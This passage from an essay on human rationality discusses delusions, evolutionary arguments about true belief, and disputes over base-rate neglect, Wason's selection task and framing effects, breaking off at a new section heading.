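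If Bortolotti is right, delusions refute any requirement that each belief fit the evidence and the person's other beliefs. They don't refute Davidson, because a man with the Capgras delusion usually recognises his neighbours, knows what a wife is, and sees that an impostor is someone to complain about. His delusion stands out because so much else is in order. He also easily passes Cherniak's test. The delusion is a problem for Stich's account, since few people can imagine making this mistake, yet doctors can easily say what the patient thinks has happened.

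Psychologists can also partly explain what produces the delusion, as the third grade of charity requires. Haydn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that these patients recognise faces but lack the usual emotional response to familiar ones. In 1997 they and two colleagues tested five patients and found that the patients' skin responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. The missing response can't be the whole explanation, because some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack it but have no delusion.

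Extreme cases are harder to judge. When a patient's speech becomes so disorganised that no interpretation of one sentence fits the next, interpreters give up, as Davidson would expect. But their failure to work out what the patient believes doesn't show that the patient has no beliefs.

### Empty, refuted and surviving versions

| Version | What could count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Belief" means a state of an ideally rational system | Nothing | Empty as a claim about people |
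| People with ordinary beliefs are fully rational | One wrong sum | Refuted |
| Everyone subscribes to the principles of decision theory | People who reject a principle after hearing both sides | Doubtful for independence, and empty if no rejection counts |
| People with beliefs are largely coherent | Someone who clearly has beliefs but hardly any that fit together | Survives, though "largely" is vague |
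| People with beliefs make some sound inferences (Cherniak) | Someone who clearly has beliefs but makes none | Survives, and demands very little |
| Never call people irrational, or only on overwhelming evidence | Well-supported accounts of how people go wrong | Fails as a rule of method |
| Call people irrational only with a supported account of what they do instead | Cases where following it hides real errors | Survives as a rule of method |

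All the surviving versions of the principle are compatible with people misjudging probabilities, neglecting base rates or failing to test a rule properly. The customer at the lemonade stand is entitled to assume that the boy knows what coins are for, and probably that he means to give her the right change, but not that he can subtract.

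## Does natural selection guarantee mostly true beliefs and rational inference?

Dennett had another reason for expecting people to reason well. He thought we could attribute beliefs even to strange creatures on another planet, provided natural selection had shaped them. He only hinted at why selection would make them rational, and Stich built the hints into an argument:

1. Natural selection favours strategies of inference that generally yield true beliefs, because animals with true beliefs cope better with their surroundings.
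2. A strategy that generally yields true beliefs is rational.
3. Natural selection therefore favours rational strategies.

Humans are the product of millions of years of natural selection. If the argument is sound, they must reason rationally, and psychologists who report widespread irrationality must have misread their results.

Philosophers who appealed to selection often claimed less than this. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) collects some of their remarks. Quine wrote in 1969 that creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions" tend to die before they reproduce. Creatures could survive to reproduce and still make many mistakes about probability. Jerry Fodor wrote in 1981 that selection "guarantees that organisms either know the elements of logic or become posthumous". The elements of logic may cover Wason's cards, but they don't include Bayes' rule.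 Dennett wrote in 1987 that selection "guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true". Like Davidson's requirement that people be largely coherent, this leaves room for many failures on probability puzzles, since most beliefs are about things like doors, cups and the way home.

Someone could defend the argument by defining a rational strategy as one that selection favours. Stich replied that this doesn't address the psychologists' claim, which was that people break the rules of logic and probability. The psychologists never denied that people's ways of reasoning had evolved.

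### Rats, rustles and false alarms

Stich's evidence against the premise about true beliefs came from experiments on rats by John Garcia and his co-workers. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, followed by enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid pellets of an unusual size or the cage. If they had eaten two foods before falling ill, their aversion depended much more on a food's novelty than on how recently they had eaten it.

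A rat in this experiment behaves as though it believes that the flavour made it ill, when in fact the radiation did. Stich suspected that such beliefs are usually false in the wild too, since rats probably catch most of their acute illnesses from germs that don't come in strange-tasting food. He had no figures for this, but he thought the possibility was enough for his argument. If most of these aversions were mistaken, no biologist would be puzzled, because a rat that avoids a harmless food loses a meal, while one that goes back to a poisonous food may die.

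Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and 5 per cent of rustles come from a predator. The animal loses 1 unit, in energy and missed feeding, if it runs away, and 100 units if it stays when there is a predator. An animal that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, while one that always stays loses an average of 5 (0.05 × 100). Selection would favour running, although 95 per cent of the alarms are false. With these losses, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent.

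Even an animal with some ability to tell predators from the wind may do worse than one that always runs. Suppose it listens first and runs from only 100 of every 1,000 rustles:

| Per 1,000 rustles, 50 of them predators | Always runs | Listens first |
|---|---|---|
| Predators it runs from | 50 | 40 |
| Predators it misses | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 950 | 60 |
| Cost of running | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost of missed predators | 0 | 1,000 |
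| Total cost | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The animal that listens makes only 70 mistakes to the other animal's 950, but its total loss is greater. If its hearing improved so that it ran from 45 of the 50 predators, while still running from only 100 rustles in all, its total loss would fall to 600 and it would have the advantage. Selection can therefore favour accuracy or work against it, depending on which mistakes remain.

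Nanay explains this with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. "Reliable" can mean that when an animal believes there is a predator, there usually is one, or that when there is a predator, the animal usually believes there is. If each flight expresses a belief that there is a predator, the animal that always runs scores 5 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second, while the one that listens scores 40 and 80. Improving one score tends to lower the other, and the best balance depends on the environment. An animal must not overlook any food where food is scarce, or be fooled by poisonous lookalikes where they are common. An animal could avoid false beliefs by having no beliefs, but Roche and Sober show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none.

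### Does caution require a false belief?

An animal that runs from a rustle need not believe that a predator made it. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, compare this to crossing a road. We look both ways even when we are almost sure that nothing is coming, because we believe that something *might* be, and that belief is true even if the road is empty. The animal could likewise believe, correctly, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a predator, and run, as decision theory recommends, because staying would be worse on average.

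This reply works for this example. The animal's flight does not show what it believes, just as the drive across town did not show whether the driver had forgotten to count the petrol. With people, we can look for more evidence by imagining, as McKay and Dennett suggest, a bet in which both mistakes are equally bad. Someone who had to stake her life on whether a car was coming would probably bet that there wasn't one, so her caution at the kerb does not come from a belief that there is. A rat cannot take such a bet, and a simple brain may have only an alarm that is on or off, rather than anything as fine-grained as a 5 per cent belief. The alarm is usually false if we take it to mean "there is a predator", but usually true if we take it to mean "there may be a predator".

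This reply is not enough to defend the premise, though, because it shows only that selection *could* have produced caution without false beliefs, not that it generally did. One reason to think it did is that an animal uses the same belief for many purposes. If it believed there was a predator behind every rustle, it might also abandon good feeding grounds or stop going to the river to drink. An accurate belief, combined with more caution when more is at stake, would serve it better. This reason is stronger for beliefs that have more uses.

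### Useful mistakes

Psychologists have built a research programme, called error management theory, on the point that some errors do more harm than others. Martie Haselton and David Buss set it out in 2000. They argued that where one kind of error regularly harmed our ancestors' chances of reproducing more than the other, selection would have favoured a bias towards the less harmful error, even if people then made more errors overall. In courtship, for example, a man who wrongly thinks a woman is interested wastes some time, while a man who fails to notice her interest may lose a chance to have children. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest and that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. McKay and Dennett report some apparent support for both predictions, and for the predictions that people expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner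 than it does and overestimate the likelihood that food is contaminated.

McKay and Dennett think many of these findings may reflect cautious or hopeful policies rather than false beliefs. A man may know that the odds are poor and still think it worth asking. The finding about sounds is harder to explain this way if people misjudge the arrival time itself rather than just stepping aside early.

McKay and Dennett then looked for false beliefs that selection had itself favoured. Each had to be a real belief, not merely a policy for action, and had to have been regularly useful in the evolutionary past. It also had to be useful in itself, not just a by-product of something useful. Delusions did not qualify. One musician, paralysed in a car accident, became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had cut off all contact and begun another relationship. The delusion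 may have protected him from despair, but that does not mean it would have helped him have more descendants. McKay and Dennett concluded that, of the cases they surveyed, only "positive illusions" qualified, such as an inflated opinion of one's own abilities or health. This was a concession by Dennett, who in 1987 had allowed only that selection might favour false beliefs in rare circumstances.

Built-in falsehoods may be rare because they tend to stop working. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead each night to give its owner extra time. Once he works this out, he will subtract the ten minutes and stay in bed. Brains make similar corrections. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are badly disabled at first, but within a few days they adjust and get about without apparent effort. A built-in falsehood can last only if the rest of the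 brain cannot check it.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the gap between truth and usefulness to argue against accepting both evolution and naturalism (roughly, the view that there is no God or anything like God). Selection acts on what animals do, he argued, so if unguided evolution produced our minds, we have no reason to expect our beliefs to be mostly true. Anyone who accepts both views then has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including those two. An article from the Evangelical Philosophical Society also relies on the claim that false beliefs are as good as true ones if they produce adaptive behaviour. In Nanay's example, a man mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger but also thinks that tigers are delicious, so he eats the cake and does well. However, he will also try to eat a real tiger. For false beliefs to produce the right behaviour in every situation, they would have to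 fit together very elaborately, whereas true beliefs can be combined freely. This answers Plantinga for beliefs about cakes and tigers, but is less help with beliefs that make little difference to what anyone does, and naturalism may be one of them.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go much further than error management theory. According to their "interface theory", perception is like a computer desktop, where the icons are useful because they hide what is going on inside the machine. They suggest that even space and time as we perceive them may have little basis in reality. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem that provides much of the mathematical case for this view.

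The theorem compares two strategies for choosing between things using sensory signals. In both, the animal uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state of the world is, given the signal. With the "Truth" strategy, it then picks the most probable state and acts as if that were the actual one. With the "Fitness-only" strategy, it averages the payoffs of all the states, weighted by their probabilities.

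The paper has an example with three foods and two signals, which we can think of as smells:

| Food | Share of all items | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, an item with smell A has a 1/13 chance of being rich, 9/13 of being fair and 3/13 of being poor. For smell B the chances are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. An animal using Truth therefore takes A to be fair food, worth 4, and B to be poor food, worth 3, so it chooses A. But the average payoffs are

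$$A: \frac{1 \times 20 + 9 \times 4 + 3 \times 3}{13} = 5 \qquad B: \frac{3 \times 20 + 3 \times 4 + 9 \times 3}{15} = 6.6$$

An animal using Fitness-only chooses B and does better, because B has a fair chance of being the rich food.

Fitness-only picks the highest average payoff by definition, so Truth can at best match its choice. Prakash and colleagues prove that when there are $n$ possible signals, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

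$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

which is 78 per cent for 10 signals and 98 per cent for 100. Animals using Truth would then die out. The probability is over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, and the proof assumes no particular connection between the two.

The rustle in the grass illustrates the theorem. An animal using Truth reasons that the rustle is most probably the wind, stays where it is, and loses 5 on average. An animal using Fitness-only runs and loses 1. Both correctly think there is a 5 per cent chance of a predator. Truth does worse because it ignores everything except its best guess. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a best guess alone, but it gives no reason to think that the winner's beliefs are false.

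Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies the same accurate probabilities so that the two could compete on equal terms. They don't think perception is really inference about the objective world, but they assume it here. In the abstract of the published version, they write that if perception is such inference, then Fitness-only does better. But a result about animals with accurate probabilities cannot show that real animals lack them.

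### One pair of eyes, many tasks

Hoffman and his colleagues made a separate argument from simulations of animals that can have only a few sensations. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain it with the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog has just four sensations to cover every level of salt, it does best when they mark how good the water is for its eggs. Water that is too salty would then feel the same as water that is too fresh. In Hoffman's simulations, this kind of perception took over the population and accurate perception died out.

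Berke and colleagues point out that the frog also has to eat. If the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, a frog that cannot tell water that is too fresh from water that is too salty will have trouble finding them. In their own simulations, the animals had to use one fixed perceptual system for several independent goals. As the number of goals grew, the fittest systems came to represent the world as it was. Assuming fixed perception is realistic for much of human vision. For instance, the two equal lines with arrowheads still look unequal after someone has measured them.

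In 2012, Hoffman and a colleague considered whether having more goals would make perception more accurate. They saw no reason why it should, but left the question open until someone had worked out the mathematics. Dalla Riva has since done so in *Between Interface and Truth*, proving that when one fixed system serves many tasks, the best system keeps apart exactly those states of the world that some task requires the animal to tell apart. It can merge the rest without doing worse at any task. Perception tuned to payoffs can win when there is a single task, as Hoffman found, but accuracy wins when there are many, within the limits of what the system can hold. Dalla Riva also takes up the objection that an animal has to regulate itself. If it senses only that its salt level is bad, it cannot tell whether to look for salt or for fresh water.

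In a reply for the Psychonomic Society, the interface theorists denied that they had attacked a straw man, saying their simulations had covered every possible definition of accurate perception. But that doesn't answer Berke's objection, which is about the number of goals. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash and colleagues argued that payoffs almost never preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of quantities from small to large. They considered the objection that many payoffs might come close to preserving it. That could be enough, since a map that is slightly out of scale still gets a traveller home. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, adds that Hoffman misunderstands evolutionary theory and refutes himself. The worry about self-refutation is that biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and animals, so if what we see hides reality, it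 is unclear why we should trust what they found.

Selection does not guarantee true beliefs, but it gives good reason to expect accuracy about things that people deal with often and in many different ways. Nanay makes a similar case for whatever directly guides movement. A mouse may be wrong about the cat nearly every time, but it will not escape unless it is right about where its hole is. Dennett may be correct that most of our beliefs are true, although nobody knows how to count beliefs. It is unclear, for example, whether believing that 3 + 1 = 4 is the same as believing that 1 + 3 = 4. His claim is safest for beliefs about doors, cups and the way home. It is much less safe for beliefs about the causes of disease or the chance that a reactor will fail, where our ancestors' mistakes either did them little harm or never arose.

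### Reliable strategies in the wrong place

Even if selection did favour strategies that generally yield true beliefs, those strategies might not be rational. Stich's example is a toad that learns from one bad experience not to eat a certain foul-tasting millipede. If someone rolls BB shot (small metal balls for air guns) past the same toad, it will keep swallowing the balls until it is full of metal, because they taste bland and it never learns to avoid them. Its strategy for deciding what to eat works well in the wild, but Stich was inclined to call it the wrong strategy for BB shot. He admitted that some people would say they had no idea what counts as rational for a toad.

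Stich therefore turned to people. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross had described a habit of expecting causes to resemble their effects, such as assuming that great events have great causes. They cited reports that the Azande of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like it, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush monkey, whose jerky movements resemble a seizure. Nisbett and Ross found the same habit in psychoanalysis and in modern popular ideas about disease and crime. Stich allowed that the habit might have served hunter-gatherers well, but it is still a bad way to look for the causes of cancer.

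A defender could say that a strategy is rational only in settings where it generally yields true beliefs. The toad would then be rational in the wild and irrational in the laboratory. But the conclusion about people would then also cover only settings like those in which their reasoning evolved. Nobody in the Stone Age had to combine a percentage with a written personality sketch. Samuels and colleagues report that some evolutionary psychologists claim people reason far better when they get information in forms their ancestors would have met. If they are right, evolution explains people's failures as well as their successes, and nobody can use it to show that the failures did not happen.

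Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, thought that some of Stich's criticisms relied on unsupported readings of the psychological experiments, but he still rejected the evolutionary argument. One of his objections was that even if rational strategies are advantageous, it does not follow that we use them, just as we can't regrow a lost arm even though it would be an advantage.

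Stich argued similarly in *The Fragmentation of Reason* that selection need not produce the best design. McKay and Dennett, who cite him, describe some of the obstacles. The right mutations have to occur, further improvements may bring diminishing benefits beyond a certain point, and selection cannot reach a better design if every route to it passes through worse ones. Their example of a flaw is the human retina, which is inside out, an arrangement no engineer would put in a camera. So a brain that handled base rates correctly might never have evolved, even if it was possible and would have been useful.

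People may also learn their ways of reasoning from one another. Natural selection explains why children can learn a language, but not why they learn English rather than Korean. If people pick up rules of inference in a similar way, their genes do not guarantee that the rules are good. A defender could answer that selection would have shaped *how* we learn, so that we pick up good rules and reject bad ones. If so, we still learn some bad rules, since Henry Coppée presented the gambler's fallacy as sound reasoning in a logic textbook. Stich found the idea of learned rules encouraging, because people who have learned bad rules can learn better ones.

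Thagard and Nisbett thought that hunting and gathering required some logic, but not enough to stop people contradicting themselves, and certainly not enough for complicated statistical reasoning. A hunter would have gone hungry if he could not work out that a deer must have taken the left fork if it had not taken the right. But he could have broken the conjunction rule, by thinking a stranger more likely to be "a fisherman and a good singer" than "a fisherman", and caught just as much. Selection therefore gives some reason to expect people to be good at simple everyday inferences, but very little reason to expect them to follow Bayes' rule or the conjunction rule. Anyone who thinks the experimenters were wrong about how people handle those rules has to find fault with the experiments or with the norms used to judge people's answers.

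## Did the experimenters apply the wrong standard?

Someone who gives the wrong answer to an experimenter's question may have given the right answer to a different one, like the girl who left her soup and expected no ice cream. Critics have argued this about several of the best-known errors. Gigerenzer complains that whenever judgments departed from logic or probability theory, Kahneman and Tversky faulted people's reasoning without questioning the norm. That is a little unfair to Tversky, who had tested whether people accept the independence axiom. But he and Kahneman were confident that Bayes' rule gives one right answer to the problem that critics have attacked most.

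### The taxicab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. Two cab companies operate in the city, Green with 85 per cent of the cabs and Blue with 15 per cent. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests him in similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, multiply the odds from the city's cabs by the strength of the testimony:

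$$\frac{15}{85} \times \frac{80}{20} = \frac{12}{17}$$

Odds of 12 to 17 that the cab was Blue make a probability of 12/29, or 41 per cent, so the cab was probably Green. Most people disagree, and both the median and the most common answer are typically 80 per cent, the same as the witness's accuracy.

Cohen thought 80 per cent was right. On his view, the number of Green cabs in the city is no evidence about this cab unless something connects it causally to the accident. In his example, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time for each disease indicates B, and the patient can be treated for only one. By Bayes' rule he probably has A (19/23, or 83 per cent), but Cohen thought he should take the treatment for B. He argued that the patient cares only about his own case and not, as a health administrator might, about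 success over many patients.

This advice is wrong for most patients whose test result is B. Of 2,000 such people, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test result is B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 follow Cohen's advice, each considering only his own case, 380 of them get the wrong treatment.

The philosopher Isaac Levi made a more careful objection in his commentary on Cohen's article. He accepted Bayes' rule but denied that 15 per cent had to be the prior. What matters is the share of Blue cabs among those that have accidents, and the problem does not give it. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes permitting people to equate a probability with a base rate from requiring them to do so, and allows that a probability judgment may be indeterminate. The answer depends heavily on the missing figure:

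| Accidents per Blue cab, compared with a Green one | Chance of Blue before the testimony | Chance of Blue after it |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 8% | 26% |
| The same | 15% | 41% |
| Three times as many | 35% | 68% |
| 5.7 times as many | 50% | 80% |

Someone who began by thinking the two colours equally likely would therefore reach 80 per cent by Bayes' rule. This supports Okasha's claim in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs* (2000) that the answers don't show whether people reasoned as Bayesians. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that the problem is incomplete, pointing out in *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* that it relies on unstated assumptions about independence or random sampling.

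Levi's objection shows that 41 per cent is not the only defensible answer. But it would defend the people who said 80 per cent only if they had ignored the mix of cabs in the city for a reason like his, and three further results suggest that they had not. In one, Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, and almost everyone answered 15 per cent. People who thought the mix of cabs irrelevant to the accident should have said 50 per cent, or that they couldn't tell. Levi could reply that people were permitted, though not required, to use the mix of cabs, but hearing a witness gave them no reason to stop using it.

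For the second result, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, a feature four times as common in one company's cabs as in the other's. The city's mix of cabs was no more a cause of the accident than before, yet people now took it into account, and their median answer was 48 per cent. Bar-Hillel suggested that people ignore a base rate when the other evidence is more specific, which is true of an eyewitness's report but not of the intercom report. Cohen's account predicts no difference between the two versions.

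Finally, Tversky and Kahneman supplied the figure Levi wanted. In this version the companies are about the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85 per cent of the accidents. The median answer fell to 60 per cent, and answers varied widely. Tversky and Kahneman thought people now treated the base rate as a cause because they could picture reckless Green drivers. The psychologist Icek Ajzen had found something similar with exams. People who heard that most of a class had passed put a student's chance of passing 34 percentage points higher than people who heard that most had failed. The gap was only 12 points when the figures described a sample that a researcher had deliberately picked to contain mostly passes or mostly failures.

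The result for the accident version has not replicated well. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, gave 337 people online one version or the other and found no significant difference, with a median answer of 75 per cent for both. This undermines Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people use causal base rates, but it undermines Cohen's argument more, because people neglected the base rate even when it was about accidents.

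Sloman also asked people which facts bore on the colour of the cab. Among those who did the cab problem first, people who said that only the testimony mattered gave a median of 80 per cent, while those who said that both facts mattered gave a median of 46 or 50 per cent, depending on the version. Many people thus answered consistently with their own view of what was relevant. That view may come from law and morality. In a study by Gary Wells that Sloman describes, people used a bus company's share of the traffic to judge how likely it was to have caused an accident, but would not hold the company liable on that basis. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), in *Veridical Verdicts*, discuss a similar case, where 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard murder a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, and a court might still have good reasons not to convict him on that figure alone,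 although the taxicab problem asks for a probability rather than a verdict.

The philosopher Michael Levin offers another defence in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem*. He argues that "right 80 per cent of the time" ordinarily means that when the witness says Blue, the cab is Blue 80 per cent of the time. On that reading, 80 per cent is already the answer, and nobody needs Bayes' rule. Levin compares the witness to a marksman, whose accuracy does not depend on how well the rest of his regiment shoots.

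The reading does not fit the other figures. If the witness were right 80 per cent of the time when he said Blue and 80 per cent when he said Green, at least 20 per cent of the cabs he saw would be Blue, because four in five of his Blue reports and one in five of his Green reports would be about Blue cabs. Only 15 per cent are. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote that he identified *each colour* correctly 80 per cent of the time, so the figure is how often he calls a Blue cab Blue, rather than how often he is right when he says Blue. Confusing the two is forgivable, and Levin may well have described what many people did. In *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, a reply to Levin, Sherry excuses their answer but does not justify it.

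None of this shows that people always neglect base rates. Koehler argues in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists have oversold the effect. Tversky and Kahneman themselves reported in 1981 that experiments with uninformative descriptions, like the one of Dick, had mixed results. In one, people relied entirely on the base rate, but in most, the description weakened the base rate's influence without removing it.

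### Choosing the most useful cards

In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people who fail the selection task are choosing evidence sensibly. Wason had marked the answers by logic, so the correct cards were those that could prove the rule false. Oaksford and Chater instead judged cards by how much each should be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty, and called their theory optimal data selection.

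Suppose you want to know whether a certain mushroom gives everyone who eats it a rash. You could question someone who has eaten it, someone who has not, someone with a rash, or someone without one. By the logic of Wason's puzzle, you need to question the person who has eaten it and the person without a rash. But if hardly anyone eats the mushroom, the person without a rash will almost certainly say she has not eaten it, and you will have learned almost nothing. Asking the person with a rash is more promising, because if she has eaten the mushroom, that is some evidence that it causes rashes.

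Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty in bits. If $p$ is the probability you give to the claim, your uncertainty is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and zero when you are sure. The value of a question is the amount by which you should expect the answer to reduce this figure. Suppose you start at one half, and the alternative is that the mushroom makes no difference. The next table gives the value of each question when mushroom-eating and rashes from other causes are both rare (5 per cent) and when both are common (50 per cent).

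| Person you question | Equivalent card | Value if both are rare | Value if both are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the mushroom | E | 0.86 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Has a rash | 5 | 0.21 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Has no rash | 4 | 0.03 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Did not eat it | C | 0 | 0 |

The order in the "rare" column matches what people do. Oaksford and Chater pooled the results of earlier studies and found that 89 per cent of people chose the equivalent of the E, 62 per cent the 5, 25 per cent the 4 and 16 per cent the C. The match depends on their "rarity assumption" that the things a rule mentions are uncommon. This is reasonable for most everyday rules. Most things are not ravens, and most are not black, so nobody would test "all ravens are black" by inspecting everything that isn't black. In 2001 Craig McKenzie and his colleagues found independent evidence for the assumption when they showed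 that people tend to phrase if-then hypotheses in terms of rare events.

The theory doesn't require people to work out logarithms while looking at four cards. In *Fast, frugal, and rational* (2003), Chater, Oaksford and colleagues distinguish rational calculation from rational description. A bird's wing is close to the shape an engineer would calculate as best, and this helps explain why it has that shape, although the bird calculates nothing.

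Unlike Wason's theory, this one predicts that if the things in the rule become common, people will choose the 5 less often and the 4 more often. Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues reported such a shift in 1997, using a simplified version of the task. But in 1999 Klaus Oberauer and colleagues, who also varied how common the categories were, reported that people's choices did not change as predicted.

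Optimal data selection also has trouble with the original puzzle. Half of all whole numbers are odd, so odd numbers are not rare. If one card in five has a vowel and half have an odd number, the same calculation makes the 4 about six times as informative as the 5. People who choose the 5 would then be using a habit that works well for ordinary rules but badly for this one. Besides, Wason's rule was about the four cards on the table, not a larger population they came from, and nothing on the back of the 5 could make the rule false. The students with higher SAT scores, who solved the puzzle more often, seem to have been better at noticing what the question was. Optimal data selection explains well why the common answer is tempting, and even why it is usually sensible, but not why it would be correct here.

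### What the choice of words gives away

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students, 72 per cent, chose the first. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of people who would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the second.

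People like a gamble better when they hear the chance of winning than when they hear the chance of losing. This is a framing effect, a change in preference caused by a change in description. Pothos and Pleskac (2022) explain in *Rethinking Rationality* that many people think a rational person's preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options.

McKenzie and Shlomi Sher pointed out that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still convey different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. Take a butcher whose mince is 75 per cent lean, which is to say 25 per cent fat, and a shopper who doesn't know whether that is good. Suppose half of all mince is leaner than average. Butchers who sell the leaner kind describe it as so much per cent lean 80 per cent of the time, and other butchers do so 40 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,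 a shopper who hears "75 per cent lean" should think it 67 per cent likely that this mince is leaner than average:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

If she hears "25 per cent fat", the figure is only 25 per cent. She should therefore prefer the first mince to the second, even though she knows that 75 and 25 make 100.

The explanation works only if speakers do choose their words this way, which McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested in 2003. People were more likely to call a glass half empty if it had started full, and half full if it had started empty. Listeners inferred from the description how the glass had started. Sher and McKenzie later got similar results with real glasses of water. The theory was proposed to solve a puzzle about listeners, but it also correctly predicted how speakers choose their words, which nobody had needed to explain.

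This explanation works less well for the disease problem. The students knew how many people would die without a programme, so "200 will be saved" left no obvious comparison for them to infer. One suggestion is that they took it to mean *at least* 200, which would make the sure option better than the gamble. If so, the effect should disappear when the problem says "exactly 200". David Mandel reported in 2014 that it did. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had found in 2013 that the effect persisted with the word "exactly", and Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found in 2016 that it persisted with clearer wording.

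Kahneman and Tversky had a further reason to call it an error. They reported in 1984 that people who reread both versions often still wanted to avoid the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to take it when they were described as lives lost, yet also wanted their two answers to agree. People who thought the versions gave them different information would have had no reason to want that agreement.

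Some animals show a similar pattern even when no words are involved. Pothos and Pleskac describe experiments in which capuchin monkeys, bonobos and chimpanzees could trade with either of two people. One offered a small amount of food and sometimes added to it, and the other offered more and sometimes took some away. The animals preferred the first, although both gave the same amount on average. A speaker's choice of words cannot explain this preference, so gains and losses probably affect preferences in some other way too. People may prefer the leaner-sounding mince for both reasons.

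### Telling an explanation from an excuse

Any answer to the taxicab problem short of certainty is correct under some prior, whose odds are the answer's odds divided by four. An answer of 60 per cent, for example, gives odds of 3 to 2, which is correct if the odds of Blue were 3 to 8 before the witness spoke. A defender who can choose the prior after seeing the answer will therefore never find a mistake. The defender can also change the theory of probability. Pothos and Pleskac mention a proposal that people who judge the Linda problem should use rules from quantum theory, under which a combination can be more probable than one of its parts.

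A reinterpretation should therefore predict something beyond the answers it was designed to excuse. Gigerenzer makes the same demand of economists. He objects that models of utility can fit all sorts of behaviour but few predict it, and he recommends fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. The mince example would pass this test only if someone measured how often butchers say "lean" before looking at what shoppers prefer. Cohen's reading of the taxicab problem fails it, as people's answers about the intercom show.

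A reinterpretation should also fit what people say when someone questions them. Tversky and Kahneman used such answers to rule out that the doctors who ranked symptoms had misread the question. But people often cannot say why they chose as they did. If a student cannot explain why she picked the 5, that does not refute optimal data selection, because a choice can be optimal even if the person making it cannot explain it. Her answer counts for more if she says that she understood the question and now sees her mistake. Hardman (2000), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubts that such responses can settle which norm is right, because someone may understand a norm and still not accept it. But they can show which question she was trying to answer, which is what a reinterpretation makes a claim about.

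A recent dispute in economics depended on this kind of check. People pay more than the average payout for small chances of a large prize, and economists often attribute this to a preference for some risks. In 2024 Ryan Oprea offered people sure payments that he had broken into pieces to look like lotteries. They misvalued these in much the same way, although the payments involved no risk, and Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour consists of mistakes caused by complexity. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues replied in 2025 that three-quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the similarity in how people valued lotteries and sure payments largely disappeared. Many participants may have thought that the sure payments were lotteries, in which case their answers are poor evidence of either a preference or a mistake about risk.

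## Do the errors disappear when questions are asked in frequencies?

Most people say that Linda is more probably a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which breaks the conjunction rule. But most obey the rule when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer (1991) used differences like this to argue against the heuristics-and-biases programme in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. He claimed that probability theory need not apply to single events such as Linda's choice of job, that errors shrink or vanish when people judge frequencies, and that "representativeness" is too vague to explain anything. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) disputed all three claims in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, and Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

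### Can a single event have a probability?

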